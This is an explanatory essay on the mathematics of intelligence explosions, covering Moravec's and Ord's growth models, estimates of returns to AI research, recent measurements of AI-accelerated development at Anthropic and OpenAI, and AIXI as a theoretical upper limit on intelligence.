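In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec tested how far he could weaken the feedback before the infinity disappeared. He began by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. A better algorithm might halve the work, a better chip design might get twice the computing from the same circuits, and a better manufacturing process might fit twice as many circuits in a given space. Together, these would make the computer eight times as fast. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, much as it did under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computers add to knowledge at a pace proportional to their own speed, that speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

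Moravec soon decided that this was too optimistic, since discoveries often make earlier ones obsolete. He weakened the link between knowledge and speed step by step, and the asymptote kept reappearing. Growth still had an asymptote when speed rose with the square of knowledge, but it was exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge. The threshold lay somewhere between these two cases, which surprised him because he would have expected no asymptote in that range.

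Suppose the first generation of machines needs two years to design the next, and the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first. The rounds would take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, in proportion to the series 1, ½, ⅓, ¼. Each round is shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit. A million rounds would take about 29 years, and the machines' speed would never become infinite.

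If the *n*th generation is instead *n*² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2⅔ months, 1½ months and so on. All the rounds together take about 3.3 years, less than in Yudkowsky's version, even though the twentieth generation is only 400 times as fast as the first, compared with more than 500,000 times if speed doubles every round. Speed can therefore reach infinity in a finite time even if it grows much more slowly than exponentially from one generation to the next.

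### The power-law equation

Most recent models of runaway growth use the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>

or reduce to it. Here *A* is the level of ability or technology, and d*A*/d*t* is the amount it gains per unit of time. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* determines how strongly the level already reached affects the next gain. If *p* is 1, a system at twice the level gains twice as much per year. If *p* is 2, it gains four times as much.

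Under this equation, each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*p*</sup> times as long as the one before. The table starts at level 1 with growth of 1% a year, as in the earlier comparison of growth curves.

| *p* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Type of growth | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long | a straight line | none |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | slower than exponential | none |
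| 1 | the same | exponential | none |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | faster than exponential | year 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | faster than exponential | year 200 |
| 2 | half as long | faster than exponential | year 100 |

When *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the level still eventually passes any finite value. To get a ceiling, a modeller has to add something to the equation, such as a shortage of materials that worsens as the level rises.

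When *p* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that reducing the exponent *p* towards 1 postpones the asymptote, and removes it only when *p* reaches exactly 1. With *p* at 1.01, the asymptote would come in year 10,000.

There are reasons why *p* might exceed 1. Solomonoff suggested in a note added to his paper that one large machine would be much more productive than several separate ones of the same total size, because its parts could share information in full detail, while human scientists have to put everything into words. Cities provide some evidence of increasing returns from size. In research that Sandberg reviews, many measures of wealth and innovation rose more than proportionally with a city's population. The researchers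 did not expect cities to reach the asymptote in their equation, because resources would run out first. A city could delay collapse with inventions that relaxed the limits, but it would need them at ever shorter intervals.

Economists have often chosen their equations to avoid such explosions. Sandberg describes an argument that a plausible history of knowledge must not reach infinity at any future date or start from zero at any past date. Only an exponent of exactly 1 meets both conditions, because a higher one breaks the first and a lower one breaks the second. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold for all time to be useful, as he also does in his comparison with theories of gravity.

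### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

Under the power-law equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that this does not hold for growth in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from August 2026, replaces *kA*<sup>*p*</sup> with any function *f*(*A*) that stays positive, and asks how long ability would take to climb through every level. At a level where ability gains *f*(*A*) a year, a small step upwards takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by *f*(*A*). The total time from the starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity is therefore

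*t*\* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity.

The curve has a vertical asymptote at time *t*\* if the total is finite; otherwise it has a value at every date, however fast it grows.

Now let ability grow at the rate *A* log *A*. Suppose again that the level starts at 1 and grows by 1% a year, but that the percentage rate rises by about 0.69 points with each doubling. (The exact formula is Moravec's version, *A*(1 + log *A*), in which the added 1 lets growth start from level 1.) The first doubling takes 53 years, the second 34 and the tenth only 9. By year 200 the level is about 595, compared with 7.4 under steady 1% growth, and by year 500 it is about 10<sup>64</sup>. But the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ do, so their total is infinite and there is no date by which all the doublings finish. Mathematicians call such growth *doubly exponential* because the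 exponent grows exponentially.

Only a narrow range of functions behaves like this. Multiplying *A* log *A* by log log *A* makes growth faster still without producing an asymptote, but squaring the logarithm in *A* log *A* restores the asymptote.

Kurzweil preferred *A* log *A* in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec. He reasoned, in a passage Sandberg quotes, that the Internet's value to each user grows only as the logarithm of the number of users, *n*, so its total value grows as *n* log *n*. He also found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) says that the Singularity he has in mind does not reach infinite levels of computation or memory, so it is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

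The point about a finite world is sound, but it is a poor reason to choose *A* log *A*. Doubly exponential growth also passes every finite limit, so a finite world would stop it too, only somewhat later. Sandberg also raises a problem with an earlier Kurzweil model that produced a double exponential. The model assumes that the resources available for computing grow at a steady rate, regardless of knowledge. If knowledge helped those resources grow, which seems likely, the asymptote would return.

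Ord arrived at the same formula by supposing that *A* is the number of AI researchers and that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. He considers this case possible but delicate, because the outcome would change if ideas became even slightly harder to find. He gives the case more weight because improvement comes in rounds. If growth were truly continuous, he thinks the case would be little more than a curiosity.

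### Rounds that take time

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the room before it is amplified again. The volume rises in steps of that length, which are short enough for a smooth curve to describe the process well enough. In AI research, a step can last months or years, because somebody has to design, train and test each system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

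If every round takes at least some fixed time, there is no asymptote, however much each round adds. Suppose *p* is 2, the starting level is 1, and the initial growth rate is 1 per year. With continuous growth, the level would pass every finite value within a year. With yearly rounds that each add the square of the current level, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It reaches about ten trillion after six years and remains finite in every later year.

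An asymptote is possible only if the rounds get shorter, and Ord proves exactly what it takes. Ability rises above every finite level by some date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many shorter and shorter stages.
- Ability grows without bound from round to round. Ord calls this the *boundlessness condition*.

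If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is finite on every date. If the times have a finite sum but ability never passes some bound, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date and the curve still stays within the bound. Neither case produces a vertical asymptote. If the sum is finite and ability eventually passes every bound, then for any level, however high, some round reaches it before the date to which the generation times add up. The curve therefore passes every level before that date.

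Far exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, and that each round multiplies ability by 2<sup>*A*</sup>, where *A* is the ability already reached. Ability grows enormously, but there is no asymptote, because the times add up without limit. Now suppose that the rounds shorten slightly faster, with the *n*th taking 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years, but that the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to ability. Ability rises by only about 21 in the first billion rounds, but it still grows without limit, and because the times add up to about 101 years, it reaches an asymptote then.

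For this reason, Ord warns against judging by *doubling time*, the time it takes for ability to double. A round that takes one second and doubles ability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. If every round takes a year but achieves more than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without any asymptote. Anyone who wants to know whether growth could run to infinity has to measure how long the rounds take, and Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report this.

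### What a shortest round does

Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes 12 months, each round is 10% shorter than the one before, and each adds 10% to capability. The rounds take 12 months, 10.8, 9.72 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 120 months. Since capability grows without bound over those rounds, its curve has a vertical asymptote at 120 months. The table shows how many months have passed by the end of a given round, both in this case and if no round can take less than a month.

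| Rounds completed | Capability (start = 1) | Months, no minimum | Months, minimum of one month per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| 24 | 9.85 | 110.4 | 110.4 |
| 50 | 117 | 119.4 | 136.4 |
| 100 | 13,781 | just under 120 | 186.4 |
| 200 | 190 million | just under 120 | 286.4 |

The two versions are identical for the first 24 rounds, which take just over nine years and raise capability only about tenfold. Without a minimum, the next round would take less than a month. With the one-month minimum, capability grows exponentially from then on, by 10% a month, slightly more than tripling each year. By month 120 it has reached about 23 times its starting value, whereas without the minimum it would have passed every finite level. Without the minimum, the hundredth round would have to be completed in about a quarter of an hour.

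A researcher who fitted the power-law equation to the first nine years would get an exponent of about 2.1 and predict an asymptote at month 120. The prediction would be wrong despite the excellent fit, because the data don't yet show how short the rounds can become.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to develop, and a better method for a model's main training might take months. Some rounds last only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that surrounds it and organises its work. But that software is a small part of what makes the system capable, so Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Better AI might shorten all these processes considerably without bringing any of them close to zero.

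Thorstad's bottlenecks therefore limit the pace of improvement and also rule out the asymptote, however large the gains in each round. They do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Infinities that come from the measure

The argument so far has treated ability as a number, but researchers can measure it on different scales. Growth that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another, as with chess ratings. Ord shows that asymptotes are more robust to changes of scale. If a quantity rises above every finite level by some date, its logarithm does too, so switching to a logarithmic scale cannot remove the asymptote.

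Other changes of scale can turn steady progress into an infinity. Engineers often measure reliability by the *mean time between failures*, which is how long a system runs on average before it fails. A system that fails at 10% of its tasks starts with an average of one failure in every 10. If its makers reduce the failure rate by one percentage point a month, it fails once in 20 tasks after five months, once in 100 after nine months, and once in about 1,000 three days before the end of the tenth month. At ten months it stops failing, and the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite.

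On this measure, growth follows the power-law equation with *p* equal to 2 and has a vertical asymptote, even though reliability has only risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%. The system may still be slow or limited to easy tasks, and another system might handle much harder ones. Unlike the other infinities, this one could occur, but it would mean only that the system could not improve any further on that measure.

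Physicists faced a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description gave an infinite value at the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from his choice of coordinates, whereas the infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates. Ord proposes the same test for AI, checking whether an infinity remains when researchers measure the same abilities differently.

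He thinks that one popular measure would fail it. The organisation METR estimates an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes in half of its attempts. This behaves somewhat like the mean time between failures. An infinite time horizon would show that the system could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly and indefinitely. The system might still lack creativity, or learn more slowly than a person from a few examples, because the test does not measure these abilities. Raw computing speed has a similar limitation. Ord points out that much recent progress has depended on training with answers that a computer can check, and even unlimited speed might not help much where a computer cannot check the answers.

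### The phases Ord expects

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to run into two separate limits, first on how short a round can be and later on ability itself. If each round adds a fixed percentage, this gives four phases:

1. While people do the research, ability grows exponentially at its ordinary pace.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential.
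3. Once the rounds can shorten no further, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. As ability nears a ceiling, whether physics, hardware or training data sets it, growth slows and the curve levels off.

The worked example begins in the second phase and enters the third after just over nine years. Suppose it also had a ceiling at a million times the starting capability, with growth slowing smoothly on the way up. Capability would reach half the ceiling about ten years after the rounds stopped shortening, and 99% of it about four years after that. Almost all of the improvement would come after the period in which the curve seemed to be heading for infinity.

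The order of the phases depends on Ord's assumptions. If ability hit a ceiling while the rounds were still getting shorter, there would be no fast exponential phase. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

Economic history offers a rough precedent for a move from one exponential to a faster one. Hanson fitted curves to estimates of the world economy over the past two million years. In his results, which Sandberg summarises, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, with rapid shifts in between. This series of exponentials fitted the record better than a single curve heading for an asymptote. But the estimates for early periods are very rough, and three eras are weak evidence of a pattern.

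Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a future asymptote, because an asymptote depends on the whole course of a process. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, but this pattern could continue forever without reaching an asymptote. A period of strongly increasing returns is still some evidence for an explosion. So are measurements showing that the rounds are getting shorter, especially if there is also reason to think they can shorten much further.

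A model that has fitted for a long time can still fail before its asymptote, as the doomsday curve for world population did in about 1970. Sandberg describes a later revision that removes the asymptote by limiting how fast people can have children, however favourable the conditions. The revised curve stops accelerating in about 2000.

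## AI systems that help to build their successors, and what has been measured

Researchers at the leading AI companies now use AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so AI already helps to produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology throughout human history has contributed to its own improvement. Blacksmiths, for example, used iron tools to make better ones, and this did not lead to runaway improvement. It is harder to determine how strong the feedback is in AI, and several groups have recently tried to measure it.

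### Returns to research

Most of the estimates start from a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes *algorithmic efficiency*, *A*. If a company needs only half as much computing as before to train a system of the same ability, *A* has doubled. The model is

d*A*/d*t* = *L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

where *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, since two teams may spend a month on the same idea. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers get only about 52% more done. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by about 24%, and if β is 0.9, by 46%.

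With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows whenever β is above zero. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

up to a constant. This is the power-law equation of runaway growth, with *p* equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds itself up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if λ/β exceeds 1. That ratio is the *returns to research*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles.

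The table takes λ as 0.6 and the first doubling as 12 months.

| β | Returns to research | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 14.8 months | 78 months | 30 years |

In the bottom row, AI does all of the research and progress still slows down. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion, although Good's word "unquestionably" suggests that it is.

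If efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage rate, the returns to research equal that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers don't have to measure λ and β separately. For example, if efficiency grew at 60% a year while effort grew at 40%, the returns would be 1.5.

### An explosion without new chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) applied this reasoning to AI that can do all of AI development, from choosing the questions to testing the result. Many sceptics, including Thorstad, point to how slowly people build chips and chip factories. Eth and Davidson asked whether better software alone could keep the process going on existing hardware.

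Eth and Davidson expect two effects from AI that fully automates AI research. First, its makers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would become much faster even if it did not keep accelerating. Second, progress could accelerate, depending on the returns to research. Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. Software had probably improved faster than the workforce had grown, which would put the returns above 1, the threshold for acceleration. If so, the first systems that fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months.

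This comparison overstates the returns because it counts only the researchers, who were also getting more computing for their experiments. Part of the progress credited to them came from that extra computing.

Computing limits are also a problem for the forecast. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, however many automated researchers there are, and training each new system can take months. Eth and Davidson accept that both limits would slow progress but think there are ways around them, because better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs in the past and could make them shorter in future.

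That is true up to a point, but a company cannot use the same gain twice. If it makes training ten times as efficient, it can train an equally good system in a tenth of the time, a better one in the same time, or a somewhat better one somewhat faster. The λ and β model cannot represent this choice because it treats improvement as continuous and leaves out the generation time.

### An estimate of the loop

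Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors tried to measure the whole loop. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as the case in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in inputs from outside, such as human labour and computing for training. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time, which is far more than Good claimed.)

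In their main calculation, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the returns to research;
- how strongly research effort rises as AI becomes more capable;
- how strongly capability rises as algorithms become more efficient.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the returns to research at 1. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. At about that rate, a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which, with returns of 1, is just enough to keep the next doubling of efficiency from taking longer.

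Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI companies are to the threshold by looking back to February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped engineers up at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that month. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required research effort to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They add that labour is only one part of research, so the real loop is probably weaker still.

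But the threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the published estimates that the paper collects vary widely. The table keeps the rest of the calculation the same, including the yearly tripling of research inputs.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Research effort needed per point |
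|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | the main round of training, at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | the main round of training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | the whole development process | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | the whole development process | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the engineers' 9% would already be enough. But the estimated returns may be too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, each unit of research is achieving less. Outsiders cannot tell how much this matters, because no company publishes what it spends on such work.

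The authors describe the result as a back-of-the-envelope calculation about the recent past. They expect each point to add more to research productivity as AI improves, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A loop that was too weak over the past two years could therefore become strong enough soon.

### What the laboratories count

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but the figures depend on how AI's role is defined. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*, points out that the graph with the 26% figure also shows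 Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work and completing none of it autonomously.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Without human help, the company's models succeeded at only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, according to figures Naam takes from OpenAI's report. So a system can meet OpenAI's definition and still need occasional human intervention.

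Counts of output are also hard to interpret. The number of lines of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Some of that code may be longer than necessary, or may do things nobody would have bothered with when code took more work to write.

Staff surveys are a more direct way to ask about productivity, but people are poor judges of it. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made engineers less productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. In May, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside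 assessment written before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, put the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times by the time of writing.

Anthropic compared Claude with its own staff on the same kinds of research decision. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Models also tend to outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

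The difference probably comes from how easily results can be checked. An optimisation problem has a score, so a model can try thousands of solutions and learn from the ones that work. Without such a test, a model that trains on its own output mostly learns to do what it already does, including its mistakes. Naam calls areas with a reliable automatic check "highly verifiable", and he expects AI to become superhuman in them, as it already has in chess. Cunningham and colleagues consider a similar split within the self-improvement loop, in which AI might rapidly get better at making algorithms efficient and use that skill to improve further at the same task. It might improve much more slowly at the judgement needed for a major breakthrough or for most other work.

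### Naam's larger gap

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while the 9% and 15% from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of this difference could come from the choice of survey. If AI had made researchers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive over the same 16 points, as the technical workers reported, each point would have added between 2% and 4½%, and the loop would be roughly three to seven times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range.

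Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in research. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolated this to about four hours for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, models succeeded 80% of the time at a task length of about 15 minutes, a sixteenth of Naam's estimate for Sol. In July, that length did not exceed the average for the year so far.

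Naam admits that the comparison isn't like for like, and I don't think a factor of sixteen can bear much weight.

OpenAI's staff can step in whenever it is convenient, and a task they rescue after ten minutes counts against the model even if the model would have recovered by itself. Staff may also assign harder tasks as the models improve, which would keep the success rate flat. Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on his blog, remained agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions.

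### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at AI systems helping to build their successors. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

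METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

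Bot Mutiny also reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

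The result also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the released models, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

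METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Researchers at Anthropic said that AI mostly assisted them and that its fully autonomous contributions did not yet drive progress. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

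METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, since staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. But if productivity did double between the two models, and research effort doubled with it, the loop in the earlier calculation would pass the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than about five points higher.

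Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The redacted evidence was apparently far from clear-cut, because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

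### A doubling, or not quite

Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

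Later figures rose with newer models. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 times because it could include models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Two differences help reconcile "about twice as fast" with "not yet by a factor of 2". The August report covered mid-July, whereas METR's estimate is for October. METR's figure of 1.9 also includes every cause of the acceleration, not only AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below 2. The same calculation gives 2.4 at the upper end of METR's confidence interval.

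Even so, METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's reviewers agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

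### Why a faster pace does not reveal a ceiling

If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then brought no further gains, progress would double in speed once and later slow as ideas got harder to find. A doubling of pace therefore does not by itself show self-sustaining acceleration. The number of researchers and the amount of computing have also kept growing throughout. METR ruled out a speed-up in the growth of training computing as the cause of the faster pace, but nobody has seen what happens when a company holds its staff and chips fixed and relies on AI for further progress.

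METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it said that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, Infobae reports.

Even a loop that is strong enough today may produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that a training run uses 101 units of computing, 100 of them in a part that AI can make more efficient and 1 in a part that it can't. If AI halves the first part three times, the total falls from 101 to 51, then 26, then 13.5. Measurements of these rounds would show hardly any sign of slowing, because the part that AI can't improve is still a small share of the total. But that part keeps the total from ever falling below 1, so all the later rounds together will reduce it by a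 factor of less than 14.

Engineers can already see limits to some parts of the process. For example, if the programs that run calculations on a chip use half its capacity, engineers can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

The supply of computing power could also limit improvement. Some better algorithms help only in very large training runs, and in the extreme case they would add nothing until developers had more chips. This limit can rise, because more capable AI brings in more money, which developers can spend on chips. But it depends on politics as well as engineering. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

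## How intelligent anything could become

Measurements of today's AI systems can show how quickly they are improving, but not where the improvement would stop. To look for that limit, theorists have described the best system there could be. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, sets a limit on how well anything could choose its actions, and an imaginary one-kilogram computer that makes full use of the laws of physics sets a limit on how fast anything could calculate.

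### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical recipe for an agent that has to do well in a world it knows nothing about. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well it is doing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly from Google DeepMind, explain what goes into the recipe:

- *Every world that a computer could simulate.* AIXI begins with all of them as candidates, including worlds that change over time and worlds with people in them.
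- *A preference for simple worlds.* Each candidate has a weight that depends on the length of the shortest program that simulates it, and every extra bit of length halves the weight. A world where a button always pays out needs a shorter program than one where it stops paying after the 4,817th press, so it starts with more weight. This weighting comes from Solomonoff. As observations arrive, AIXI discards the candidates that they contradict.
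- *The highest expected reward.* AIXI considers every possible plan, works out what reward it would bring in each remaining world, and averages the results using the weights. It takes the first action of the best plan, looks at what happens, and repeats the calculation.

Suppose only two worlds were possible. In world A, the red button earns points, and the shortest program for that world is 3 bits long, so world A has a weight of 1/8, or 4/32. In world B, the green button earns points, and the shortest program is 5 bits long, so world B has a weight of 1/32. The agent gets two presses and earns half a point each time it chooses the correct button.

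| Strategy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red both times | 1 | 0 | 4/32 |
| Green first, then red if green didn't pay | ½ | 1 | 3/32 |
| Red first, then green if red didn't pay | 1 | ½ | 4½/32 |
| Knowing the world in advance | 1 | 1 | 5/32 |

AIXI would try red first and switch if necessary. It is the best agent on the weighted average, but not in every world, since an agent that started with green would do better in world B. No agent that has to discover which world it is in can match the bottom row.

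### A scale with a top

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter turned this calculation into a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*μ*, *π*)

where the sum runs over every computable world *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world, and *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. In the example, the last column of the table is this score.

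The score has a maximum because no world can contribute more than its weight, and the weights add up to no more than 1. (The programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight within this limit.) AIXI is defined as the agent that chooses its actions to maximise this score, so no agent can score higher. Anyone who doubts that it is the most intelligent agent possible therefore has to dispute the measure.

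### What the best agent lacks

AIXI cannot run on any computer. Assigning the weights requires determining which programs eventually produce a result, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. Hutter concludes that real systems can keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it. By this measure, a real system always has room for improvement, although eventually there may be too little to matter.

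AIXI is also far from omniscient. It scores 4½ in the example instead of 5 because it has to press a button to find out which one gives a reward. It experiments only as long as it expects the knowledge to be worth the reward it gives up, and stops once it is certain enough. In the real world, experiments also take time. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate the weather, living things or economies precisely enough to replace observation, so even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of many experiments.

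AIXI also does not appear in any of the worlds it considers, because a computer could simulate all of them and AIXI itself is not computable. It therefore can't take into account that it is a machine inside the world that somebody might damage, or that it might have to deal with a second AIXI. A recent extension of the theory addresses both problems.

### Objections to the measure

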